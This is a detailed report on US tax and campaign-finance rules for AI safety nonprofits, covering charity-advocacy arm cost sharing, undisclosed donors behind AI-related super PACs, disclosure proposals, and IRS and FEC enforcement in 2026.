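**Websites.** In 2009 the IRS found that a charity had intervened in a campaign by hosting its advocacy arm's endorsements on its website. The arm had paid its share of the site's costs, and the endorsements appeared only on the arm's own pages, which carried its logo. But the charity's logo appeared on all of those pages too. Paying a fair share is not enough if readers see the endorsement under the charity's name, so an arm that endorses candidates should have its own site. In 2008 the IRS told its examiners not to pursue charities merely for linking to a related group's home page, but that instruction would not cover a link that reads "see our endorsed candidates".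 If the organisations share a social media account, the arm should own and pay for it.

A charity and its advocacy arm may work on the same issue at the same time if the charity has its own reasons for doing so. But the charity may not let the arm use its educational material for campaigning. For example, if the charity compiles a record of votes on AI bills, the arm generally can't use that record to promote the candidates it endorses. The charity's non-partisan voter registration is also riskier in a district where the arm is campaigning for a candidate.

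### Grants from the charity to the arm

A charity that wants to keep a grant to its advocacy arm out of its lobbying total must make a "controlled grant". It limits the money to a specific project that a charity could carry out itself, such as a study of AI accidents, and keeps records of how the arm spends it. The money may not cover the arm's fundraising or general overheads. Schadler and Ratliff advise a written agreement that forbids election work and requires regular reports.

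The charity may instead pay for the advocacy arm's lobbying, but a carelessly drafted grant agreement can use up the charity's grassroots lobbying allowance. Unless the agreement limits grassroots lobbying, a charity that has made the 501(h) election must count the grant as grassroots spending, up to the amount the arm spent on grassroots lobbying, and the rest as direct lobbying.

Suppose a charity with a $3 million budget gives its advocacy arm $100,000 for lobbying, and the arm spends $70,000 on grassroots lobbying and $200,000 on direct lobbying that year. If the grant agreement doesn't limit grassroots lobbying, $70,000 of the grant counts against the charity's $75,000 grassroots ceiling and $30,000 counts as direct lobbying. If the agreement lets the arm use only $10,000 of the grant for grassroots lobbying, and the arm documents that it complied, $10,000 counts as grassroots lobbying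 and $90,000 as direct, even if the arm did exactly the same work.

Loans need as much care as grants. A charity may lend to its advocacy arm for a fixed term, at a market rate and with security, but not for election work. In one case the IRS treated a loan to a related organisation, regardless of its interest rate, as a political contribution because the charity had done nothing to stop the borrower from using the money in campaigns. An unpaid invoice for shared staff can look like such a loan.

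The organisations may send a joint fundraising letter if each pays its share of the cost, for example in proportion to what it raises. But they should not ask for election money and gifts to the charity in the same letter.

### Who pays for a shared policy director?

Suppose a charity employs a policy director on $150,000 a year. She spends 60 per cent of her time on the charity's research, 30 per cent on lobbying for the advocacy arm and 10 per cent on the arm's endorsements of candidates. Her benefits and payroll taxes cost another $30,000. The charity has five full-time programme staff, and only she works for the arm. Rent, equipment and administration cost $200,000.

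The model agreement in *The Connection* divides overheads by the hours of programme staff. The arm uses 40 per cent of one person's time out of five, or 8 per cent of the total, so it pays $16,000 of the $200,000. Her own fifth of the overheads is $40,000, which divides like this:

| | Charity's research (60%) | Arm's lobbying (30%) | Arm's endorsements (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $90,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
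| Benefits and payroll taxes | $18,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Overheads | $24,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$132,000** | **$66,000** | **$22,000** | **$220,000** |

The charity pays $132,000 and the advocacy arm pays $88,000. If the charity billed the arm only for her salary, it would collect $60,000 and in effect give the arm the other $28,000.

If the charity pays for everything, the $66,000 spent on lobbying counts as the charity's own lobbying. A charity with a $3 million budget could spend that much within its $300,000 ceiling, although it would nearly fill the grassroots ceiling if the director had been organising calls to Congress. The $22,000 spent on endorsements is campaign intervention, for which there is no allowance. The charity would owe a 10 per cent tax of $2,200, plus a further $22,000 if it did not correct the breach in time, and it could also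 lose its tax exemption.

The annual percentages can hide a problem with timing. Endorsement work mostly happens just before elections, and 10 per cent of a year is about five weeks. Suppose the arm pays a flat 40 per cent each month and the director spends all of October on endorsements. Her time that month costs about $18,300, but the arm pays only about $7,300. The charity has advanced about $11,000 for election work, even if the figures balance by December. A fixed percentage suits someone whose work is much the same every month, so this director should fill in time sheets instead, and the arm would do well to pay for her October work in advance.

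A useful time sheet has separate codes for education, direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying, federal elections, state elections, fundraising and administration. The same record can then support the invoice, the charity's lobbying return and the advocacy arm's calculation of how much of its work is political.

### How AI safety groups have arranged themselves

| Group | Charity | Social welfare group | Super PAC |
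|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Center for Responsible Innovation | Americans for Responsible Innovation | |
| Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | | |
| PauseAI US | PauseAI US | Planned | |
| Encode | | Encode AI Corporation | |
| ControlAI | | ControlAI (in the US) | |
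| Public First | | Public First Action | Three PACs |
| Guardrails | | One | Guardrails Alliance |

An empty cell means only that no published document has established such an entity, since groups do not always advertise their affiliates.

The Center for AI Safety (2025) and the CAIS Action Fund are the clearest example of a charity with an advocacy arm. Each states its own tax status, and CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* lists a separate executive director, Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* shows that the arm began small, with two employees, $718,870 in revenue and $139,139 in spending in 2023. In 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists almost as much as the charity itself could lawfully spend on lobbying, which shows why the Center needed a second organisation.

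The Action Fund's website is on a subdomain of the charity's domain, which matters little while the Fund remains non-partisan. If the Action Fund began endorsing candidates, a completely separate site would be safer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a charity called the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). According to CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, ARI does lobbying, advocacy and "political activities", while CRI does research and education. The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement, but each spends its donations only on its own work. CRI's page is on ARI's website, which is safer than putting ARI's page on CRI's website, because a social welfare group such as ARI may publish anything that a charity may. The pair still needs more separation than one that only lobbies, because ARI's 2023 filing, reproduced in Cause IQ's *Americans for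 Responsible Innovation*, describes a programme of building relationships with candidates as well as officials.

The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US both lobby as charities. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, its founder described setting up both a charity and a PauseAI US Action Fund, which could take more than a year and a half. Meanwhile, the group received grants through Manifund, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that lets a new project use its charity status. PauseAI US later closed its Manifund project because it had obtained its own charity status. PauseAI's *Tax deductible donations* describes PauseAI Global as a separate Dutch charity.

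Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* identifies Encode as a 501(c)(4). Encode formally sponsored SB 53 in California and helped pass the RAISE Act. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute and several foundations. Private foundations may not pay for its lobbying, so much of its legislative work probably depends on other money. Encode's *Donate* page mentions gifts from rank-and-file employees at all the frontier AI companies.

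ControlAI's *About Us* describes a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit company in Britain. ControlAI's foreign staff would have to stay out of any decisions about American election spending.

Public First and Guardrails are the groups built for elections. Guardrails Action, which is probably the social welfare group in the Guardrails network, wrote candidates a letter in October that a charity could not lawfully have sent. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that the group threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulation.

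### Is an advocacy arm worth having?

A charity's best reason to form an advocacy arm is to do work it cannot lawfully do itself. In elections, that includes endorsing even one candidate. For lobbying, Schadler and Ratliff think an arm may not be worthwhile for a single campaign but has clear advantages for a longer effort. They give no minimum budget for forming an arm. Given the lobbying formula, the amount of lobbying planned is probably a better guide than the charity's size.

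Suppose an advocacy arm would cost $50,000 a year in legal advice, accounting and administration. A charity with a $3 million budget wants to spend $400,000 a year on direct lobbying, $100,000 over its ceiling. It could pay the 25 per cent tax on the excess, $25,000, which is half the cost of the arm. It would keep its exemption, because its spending would stay below 150 per cent of the ceiling, and its donors would keep their deductions. Few boards would want a public return that showed them breaking the limit every year, but a small overrun is a poor reason to build a second organisation. If the charity wants to spend more than $450,000 a year on direct lobbying, it needs the arm to protect its exemption. For grassroots lobbying the threshold is $112,500, so a group that wants to run national adverts asking people to call Congress will need an arm much sooner than one that sends experts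 to meet legislators.

An advocacy arm also gives donors a clear choice between deductible gifts for research and non-deductible gifts for advocacy. But the arm needs initial funding, which private foundations seldom provide. Schadler and Ratliff suggest asking the charity's existing donors, especially those who have already reached the annual limit on their deductions. If the arm cannot raise enough to pay its share of the salaries, the charity ends up subsidizing it, which puts the charity at risk.

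Setting up the arm is fairly simple. It needs articles of incorporation, bylaws, a board, a tax number and a bank account, and it must notify the IRS within 60 days. The lasting burden is keeping two sets of accounts, returns and minutes, preparing monthly invoices, and collecting time sheets from researchers who may resent filling them in. One reason to have the charity employ everyone and bill the arm is that charity staff can generally qualify for the federal programme that forgives student loans after public service, while staff of a social welfare group generally can't.

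Reputational damage is harder to estimate. If a technical institute's affiliate attacks a senator, the senator's colleagues may stop reading the institute's reports, even if the two organisations have different boards and every invoice is correct. CRI argues, by contrast, that separate organisations can reach different audiences more effectively. That seems plausible where the names and staff differ, but less so where the arm shares the charity's name and its best-known researcher. Giving the arm more independence makes the separation more convincing but leaves the charity less able to stop it from doing something embarrassing.

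Some groups avoid the problem by having only one organisation. The Center for AI Policy chose 501(c)(4) status because it allowed more influence on policy, although donors could not deduct their gifts. A research charity can instead keep its 501(c)(3) status and lobby within its limit. Supporters who want to do election work can give their own money to groups such as Public First Action. Remaining a single charity is usually better for an institute with a few researchers that comments on one or two bills a year, because it avoids the risk of misallocating costs shared with an affiliate.

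## Are AI safety groups using dark money?

One AI safety network is using dark money. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had passed about $24.3 million to super PACs without naming its donors, which is legal. The label does not fit most other AI safety organisations. Charities may not pay for election work at all, and social welfare groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are known for lobbying, not for funding super PACs.

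### What can voters find out, and when?

A super PAC must name its donors, but when a donor is an organisation, the super PAC names only the organisation. A voter who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC finds Public First Action listed as a donor, with an amount and a date, but can't see who gave Public First Action the money.

Tax records don't supply the missing information, because the tax code forbids the IRS to publish donors' names unless the recipient is a private foundation or a political organisation. So although the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) ended social welfare groups' duty to report those names, it didn't reduce what the public could see.

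The group's annual return, Form 990, arrives too late to help voters. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a group that uses the calendar year must file by 15 May of the next year and can get an automatic six-month extension. Public First Action's return for 2026 may therefore not appear until November 2027. It will show totals, and usually the size of each large gift, but not donors' names.

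A group that buys its own adverts urging people to vote for or against a candidate must disclose more. The rule comes from a dispute over Crossroads GPS, a conservative group that spent money on a 2012 Senate race and did not name the donors behind it. An FEC regulation required groups to name only people who had given to support the particular advert being reported, and donors could easily avoid doing that. CREW sued, and a district court struck the regulation down in 2018. In August 2020 an appeals court agreed that it conflicted with the statute "twice over", according to the FEC's summary of the case.

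Under guidance that the FEC (2018) issued after the first ruling, a group that spends more than $250 on independent expenditures must file a report naming everyone who gave it more than $200 that year to influence federal elections. That includes donors whose money the group passed to a super PAC. But a group that buys no independent expenditures itself, and leaves them all to its super PACs, does not have to file the report.

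Paul Ryan of the campaign-finance group Common Cause predicted in 2018 that big spenders would find "an easy end run" around the new standard (*FEC releases new guidance for disclosure of certain donors to political nonprofits*). One way around it is to pay through a super PAC, and another is to avoid asking for votes. The law firm TRSG (2020) told clients that adverts praising or criticising a candidate without clearly urging a vote do not trigger this kind of disclosure. If such an advert runs on television shortly before an election, the group may have to report it as an electioneering communication, but it names only donors who gave specifically for those adverts.

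Suppose an AI researcher gives $1 million on 1 September 2026 to help candidates who favour regulation, and the recipient spends it or passes it on within the month:

| Route | What a voter could learn before 3 November |
|---|---|
| Straight to a super PAC | Her name, employer and gift, by 20 October at the latest |
| To a social welfare group, which decides to give $1 million to a super PAC | The group's name and the amount, but not her name |
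| To the same group, on condition that it passes the money to that super PAC | Her name, if everyone obeys the law, because she is the true source |
| To a social welfare group, for its own adverts urging a vote | The group's name within a day or two of the spending, and hers by 15 October |
| To a social welfare group, for adverts that praise a candidate's record | At most the group's name |

Her name never has to become public in the second and last rows, and in the others it may not become public until after the vote. If she had given to the super PAC on 20 October, it would not have had to report the gift until 3 December. If she had paid for the group's own adverts that late, the group would not have had to name her until the end of January.

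Similarly, Public First sent $2 million to the super PAC backing Alex Bores before the New York primary. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that four Anthropic employees had given Public First $2.15 million in the few days before. None of the four hid their names, but the report naming them was not due until after the vote. Sledge found that the two AI networks put $21.3 million into that contest, out of $50.7 million for all the primaries.

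### The accusation against Public First Action

In April 2026 Transformer argued that Public First Action was being secretive in politics while criticising AI companies for being secretive about their technology. The group's website named "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, and the group wanted developers to publish enough about their models for outsiders to check them. Yet it had moved at least $5.5 million into super PACs and declined to comment on who had donated the money.

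Anthropic was the only publicly known donor, and its gift came with a ban on using it to influence federal elections. Transformer therefore reasoned that the whole $5.5 million must have come from other donors. This is the most damaging part of the article, because it means the only gift the public knew about could not have paid for the adverts.

The later figures strengthen the accusation. The network's three super PACs reported raising about $34.1 million by 30 September, but that total includes $4.3 million that one of them passed to the other two. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of the remaining $29.8 million, or 82 per cent, so unnamed donors paid for most of the network's campaign advertising.

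Its main opponent's super PAC names its donors, so anyone who saw one of its adverts could look up who funded it. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which accuses the opponent's network of a different kind of concealment, lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, and $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

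The adverts gave voters little help in working out what the sponsors cared about. Koltai found that in Texas, Defending Our Values promoted a Republican and Jobs and Democracy promoted a Democrat, with messages about President Trump that differed to suit the audience. Neither advert mentioned AI. Leading the Future's super PACs also tailored their messages, praising one candidate for fighting "MAGA" and another as a "MAGA warrior". When an advert doesn't reveal its sponsors' interests, the donor list may be a voter's only clue to them.

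Transformer acknowledged that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Disclosure about an AI model helps the public judge whether it is dangerous, while disclosure about campaign money helps prevent corruption. Someone can consistently think the first matters far more, but the comparison is still fair because both let outsiders check a powerful organisation instead of trusting it.

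### The charge of a coordinated network

Officials and industry allies make the broader charge that effective altruists secretly organised the whole campaign for AI regulation. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, calls the movement's organisations a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. The following month, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits.

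Effective altruists have funded much of the field, but a good deal of that funding is publicly disclosed. Good Ventures, for example, is a private foundation, so it has to publish its donors and grants. Shared funders and beliefs don't show that anyone directs the whole field, and the groups disagree about a lot, including whether to work with AI companies.

Nobody outside Public First Action can say how much of the $24.3 million in undisclosed money came from effective altruists, from Anthropic employees or from people with no connection to either. Critics therefore can't prove their claims about the donors, and the group can't convincingly deny them. People also assume the money came from the donor they have heard of. Citation Needed, for example, describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, although the company's gifts may not pay for the network's election work.

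### How good are the replies?

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Groups across the political spectrum do the same, and the law allows it as long as donors do not earmark their gifts for a super PAC and elections are not the group's major purpose.

A group that only buys election adverts is in a much weaker legal position. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) describes a complaint against Conservatives Network, a 501(c)(4) that spent more than $600,000 on one advert supporting a Senate candidate and then went dormant. Campaign Legal Center argues that the group should have registered as a political committee. The comparison with Public First Action is limited, because Public First Action has a large programme of education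 and advocacy. Transformer, however, criticised Public First Action for expecting more openness from others than it practises, and never called the arrangement illegal, so showing that it is lawful does not answer the criticism.

Donors can also have a tax reason for giving through a social welfare group, or 501(c)(4). A donor whose shares have risen in value owes tax on the gain if she gives them to a super PAC, but not if she gives them to a 501(c)(4). Many AI company employees hold such shares. Giving through a 501(c)(4) is therefore not in itself evidence that a donor wants secrecy. But the tax advantage doesn't explain why the group keeps donors' names private, since a donor could take the advantage and still agree to be named.

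**Anthropic's openness.** Anthropic announced both of its gifts, though it had no duty to. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company secretly bought campaign adverts, but it would have been stronger if Anthropic had published the restriction on the first gift from the start. The announcements give no information about the donors who did pay for the adverts.

Fear of retaliation is the best argument for donor privacy in 2026. A researcher who funds candidates whom their employer's president opposes may worry about promotion, and one whose work depends on federal money may worry about an administration that attacks the AI safety movement by name. Pressure has already worked on a named donor on the other side. Curi attributes Brockman's withdrawal of his second $25 million partly to a revolt inside OpenAI.

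Still, many people in exposed positions have given under their own names, including OpenAI staff who oppose the company president's politics, a Google DeepMind employee and Anthropic's chief executive. Public First Action told Transformer only that its general policy is not to discuss donors, so there is no public evidence that its donors asked for secrecy because they feared reprisals. Brockman's case can also support disclosure, since one purpose of disclosure is to let people learn how powerful executives use their money and object, as his colleagues did.

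The Constitution limits the government's power to make nonprofits disclose their members and donors. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. Members whose names had become known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their large donors. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had seldom used them for that and had accidentally published many of them. Six justices held that a rule affecting tens of thousands of charities had to fit its purpose much more closely.

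Neither case was about election spending, where the Supreme Court has been much more willing to accept disclosure requirements. In the Crossroads case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on *Buckley* and *Citizens United*, which both upheld disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to limiting speech. *Buckley* also allowed exceptions for groups that can show a reasonable probability that their donors will face threats, harassment or reprisals. The Supreme Court later granted one to the Socialist Workers Party.

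These decisions would probably protect a charity's list of supporters from a state official who has no good reason to see it, but they do not give Public First Action a general right to hide who pays for campaign adverts. Its donors are anonymous because Congress has not required the group to disclose their names, though it very likely could.

### Are the industry's groups more open?

Leading the Future's super PAC is more open about its donors than Public First's network, but the rest of the industry side is not. Leading the Future has its own social welfare group, Build American AI, which promotes light regulation and does not name its donors. According to Transformer, the group almost certainly has donors besides Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites press reports that the group has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

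In April, Public First Action was the only AI-related social welfare group that Transformer found passing money to super PACs. If Build American AI spends its money on general messages about AI, that is issue advocacy, and voters have less need to know who funds it. But issue advocacy still affects politics, and Public First Action also spends much of its other money on it.

Innovation Council Action, the group led by Taylor Budowich, shows how little outsiders can learn about such an organisation. It launched in March with a claimed $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by the group, no gifts to political committees and no adverts on Google or Meta. A video it had posted on YouTube had 15 views. The group insisted that reports of its spending plans were accurate.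 Outsiders can't check whether the $100 million exists until the group files a tax return, which won't include the donors' names.

#### Hidden vendors

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center accused two of Leading the Future's super PACs of hiding whom they paid. Super PACs must report anyone they pay more than $200 in a year. Think Big, which supports Democrats, had paid 96.8 per cent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, which supports Republicans, had paid 94.4 per cent to Summit Ridge Media Group. The two companies received more than $10.5 million in total. By late October Leading the Future's network had sent over $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

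Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including, in Think Big's case, polling, research, television adverts, direct mail and text messages. Campaign Legal Center concludes in its complaint that other firms did the work and the two companies only passed on the money.

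Using a contractor that hires other firms is normal, and a committee does not usually have to list them all. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to itemise its media firm's payments to others. The firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Delaware companies seem to fall short on all three. The FEC has also acted against committees that used a vendor to hide whom they were paying. In one case, a Senate candidate in Louisiana had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because he didn't want voters to connect him with David Duke, the white supremacist linked to the phone-bank company.

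The complaint may still fail. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar one, partly because they thought a committee must report whom its vendor paid only if the vendor is a mere conduit. On that view, Campaign Legal Center would have to show that Lantern and Summit Ridge did no real work of their own. Its evidence is circumstantial but seems strong enough to justify an investigation.

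Voters lose less when a group hides its vendors than when it hides its donors. A polling firm usually wants only its fee, while a donor of $1 million may want something from the winner. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid attention, because fighting AI regulation is unpopular and the parties press consultants to work for one side only. But vendors' names matter for enforcing other rules. If a super PAC and a candidate share an advertising firm, the firm could pass on the campaign's private plans, and nobody can check for that without knowing the firm's name.

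The industry's super PACs may therefore have broken the law by hiding information less important than what Public First Action has lawfully hidden.

### What would disclosure cost?

The best-known proposal for naming the original donors is the DISCLOSE Act. Democrats have introduced versions of it in Congress since 2010, and Senate Republicans blocked it in 2022. It would require groups that spend $10,000 or more on elections to name donors of at least $10,000, and it would trace money passed from one group to another. Donors could stay private if they bar a group from using their gifts in elections and the group keeps that money in a separate account. Under such a law, Public First Action would have to name the large donors behind its $24.3 million, but it probably would not have to name Anthropic.

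Arizona voters approved a similar rule for state campaigns in 2022. A group there must tell donors that it may use their money for campaign advertising and give them a chance to refuse. This addresses a reasonable objection to disclosure, that people who gave for research or lobbying should not be named as funders of ads attacking a candidate they like.

Even if groups had to name their original donors, voters could still learn the names too late. Lead Left, a super PAC unconnected with AI, timed its spending around the reporting deadlines so that primary voters could not see its donors until after the vote, and Campaign Legal Center accepts that this is legal. Congress could require super PACs to report large gifts within 48 hours in the weeks before an election, as candidates already must. Under that rule, New Yorkers would have known about the four Anthropic employees' gifts before voting.

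Campaign Legal Center has also asked the FEC to make committees report more of their subcontractors. In its September report on the AI industry, the group calls for better disclosure but considers it only part of the answer. It also wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, and it counts Anthropic among the companies buying influence.

Public First Action does not have to wait for any of this. It could keep a separate account for election work, tell donors that it will publish the names of those who give $10,000 or more to that account, and fund its super PACs only from there. It would have to ask past donors for permission to name them, since some may have given on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.

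Naming donors would mainly cost the network the money of those who refused to be named. If they accounted for a quarter of the $24.3 million, it would lose about $6 million. The group may reasonably think that such a substantial loss matters more than being accused of inconsistency. But naming donors would not put it at a special disadvantage against Leading the Future, which raised $125 million from people and companies it had to name.

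Under this arrangement, a donor could still stay anonymous by paying for the group's educational work, which would free other people's money for elections, as Anthropic's gifts do. Public First Action could partly address this by publishing the size of each large gift to its non-election work, even without the donor's name.

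## Who enforces these rules, and how great is the risk?

The IRS and the FEC enforce these rules, but neither did so much in the 2026 election. The IRS seldom acts against charities over campaign activity, and the FEC has had too few commissioners to penalise anyone since spring 2025. AI safety groups have more reason to worry about selective enforcement, because the Treasury has reportedly drawn up plans against left-leaning nonprofits, and senior officials have attacked effective altruism by name. Even so, an AI safety charity is much more likely to lose a funder or run up legal bills than to lose its tax exemption.

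### How often does the IRS act?

After the 2004 election, the IRS examined charities that had drawn complaints about campaigning. By February 2006 it had finished 82 examinations and found some prohibited activity in nearly three-quarters of them. Most involved a single incident, for which the IRS sent a written warning. It proposed revoking tax-exempt status in three cases, or just under 4 per cent, none of them a church. Because all of these charities had drawn complaints, the risk for an ordinary charity was far lower.

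Enforcement became rarer still after a scandal in 2013. That May, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that IRS staff had selected applications for tax-exempt status for extra review based on names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots". The inspector general examined 296 applications that staff had flagged for possible campaign work. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and refused none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still waiting, some after more than three years. The acting commissioner lost his job. In 2017 the inspector general found that staff had also singled out names associated with the left, such as "Progressive" and "Occupy".

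The IRS then largely stopped policing political spending by social welfare groups. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the agency had received thousands of complaints about such groups since 2015 but had not revoked any exemptions for breaking the spending rules. Enforcement of the campaign ban on charities has also been rare under Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump, according to Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026). *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* (Hamill, October 2026) still described the IRS as not litigating such cases.

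The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's workforce had also shrunk by about a quarter, from about 102,000 to about 76,000. Fewer staff should mean fewer audits, but the remaining audits won't necessarily be fairer. If the IRS can examine only a handful of politically active charities, one politically motivated choice makes up a larger share of the total.

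There are some signs that enforcement is changing. In *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny*, Cohn (2026) reports that IRS officials want better compliance from exempt groups and are using whistleblowers to get it. A former employee with a copy of a charity's Slack messages could be very useful to the IRS.

A charity also can't assume that today's attitude will last. Brian Galle, a law professor at Berkeley, told Bloomberg Government that the next administration could still pursue violations committed in 2026. The IRS generally has three years to examine a tax return, so it could examine a 2026 return filed in May 2027 until May 2030. A new president who takes office in January 2029 would therefore have about sixteen months to act.

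### What happens in an examination?

*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez 2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes three tools the IRS can use. In a compliance check, the IRS reviews forms the charity has already filed and asks whether its activities fit its tax status. Taking part is voluntary, but the IRS may open an audit if the check raises concerns. In an audit, it can examine the charity's books and question its officers and staff. Electioneering or excessive lobbying can trigger an audit. A criminal investigation deals with suspected crimes such as lying to the IRS, and agents can use surveillance, subpoenas and search warrants.

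An audit that goes badly usually runs like this:

1. The IRS writes to the charity, names the tax years it is examining and asks for documents. For campaign activity, these are likely to include emails, minutes, adverts and staff time records.
2. The examiner interviews staff and writes a report. If the report proposes revocation, the charity normally has 30 days to appeal within the IRS.
3. The IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, which had no part in the audit, reviews the case. It can settle.
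4. If the charity loses, the IRS issues a final letter revoking its exemption. The charity then has 90 days to ask a court for a declaration that it still qualifies. It can choose between the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims and the federal district court in Washington.

A charity can also go to court if the IRS has not decided its case within 270 days, provided the charity has taken all reasonable steps to get a decision. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) correctly notes that a revocation has to survive an examination, an appeal and a federal court, and that no official can revoke an exemption by press release. But the charity has to pay for lawyers at every stage and can lose its donors long before it wins.

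Donors get only limited protection while the court case continues. If the charity eventually loses, an individual can still deduct up to $1,000 in total for gifts made between the published notice of revocation and the court's decision. This helps a charity with thousands of small donors but does little for one that depends on a few wealthy donors.

If the IRS thinks a charity's campaign spending is flagrant, it can demand the section 4955 tax immediately and ask a court to stop further political spending. Churches have a protection that secular charities lack. Before the IRS may begin a church tax inquiry, a senior Treasury official must record in writing a reasonable belief that the church has broken the rules.

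The Church at Pierce Creek argued unsuccessfully that the IRS had singled it out for its views, and an AI charity would find that argument just as hard to win. Its best evidence would be an official's written instruction to target it, or a very similar group with opposing views that the IRS had left alone.

New groups applying for exemption may have a better chance of suing the IRS. In *Z Street v. Koskinen* (2015), a federal appeals court let a pro-Israel group sue the agency for allegedly delaying its application because of its views on Israel. The Anti-Injunction Act, which ended the churches' case in Texas, did not bar the suit, because the group was challenging the delay rather than trying to stop a tax.

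### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to take any major action. Only two remain, both Democrats. Staff have continued to process campaign-finance reports, but the agency can't decide enforcement cases or issue advisory opinions (Greenwood 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). Voters can therefore still look up who has given to Jobs and Democracy PAC, but nobody can get an official answer on whether a planned arrangement between a super PAC and a campaign is legal.

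CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* reported on 7 October, four weeks before the midterms, that the FEC could not enforce campaign finance rules. By December, the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 cases, according to Greenwood (2026), *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Nearly a third of those were close to the five-year limit for bringing a case, so around a hundred may expire.

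A quorum may return soon. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines to send two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate. The Senate had not voted on them by early December. Republicans hold 53 seats until the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take the majority. Greenwood thinks confirmation is likely.

Enforcement could remain weak even after a quorum returns. The law requires four votes to pursue a case, so a four-member commission of two Democrats and two Republicans would have to be unanimous. The commissioners might well agree on a case involving a straw donor or a foreign gift, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a social welfare group that gives $24.3 million to super PACs has elections as its major purpose.

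AI groups should still be careful. Under the five-year limit, a new commission could act until mid-2031 on a breach committed before New York's June 2026 primary. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can also ask a court to declare the delay unlawful. If the court does so and the FEC doesn't comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the accused group directly. A weak FEC can therefore leave a group facing a determined opponent with good lawyers instead of a slow and divided agency. The Justice Department can also prosecute deliberate violations without the FEC.

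### The reported Treasury plan

On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that advisers close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a plan to review nonprofits' tax exemptions. *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026) relied on three unnamed sources and named Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations as possible targets. Penalties under consideration ranged from fines to revoking tax exemptions. The plan's stated purpose was to deal with "bogus" charities, including any with a "substantial illegal purpose".

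Taxing all three organisations at the 21 per cent corporate rate would have raised about $165 million for 2024, according to the newspaper's figures. The Soros network would have owed $163.6 million of that, and the Southern Poverty Law Center about $354,000.

Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, both Democrats, wrote to Bessent and the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, on 2 September (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They cited the *Post*'s report that officials wanted to finish "a good chunk of the crackdown" before the midterms, and argued that a charity's legal status shouldn't depend on whether the government can act before election day. They asked for the plan, the names of the officials who had recommended targets, and the criteria for choosing those targets.

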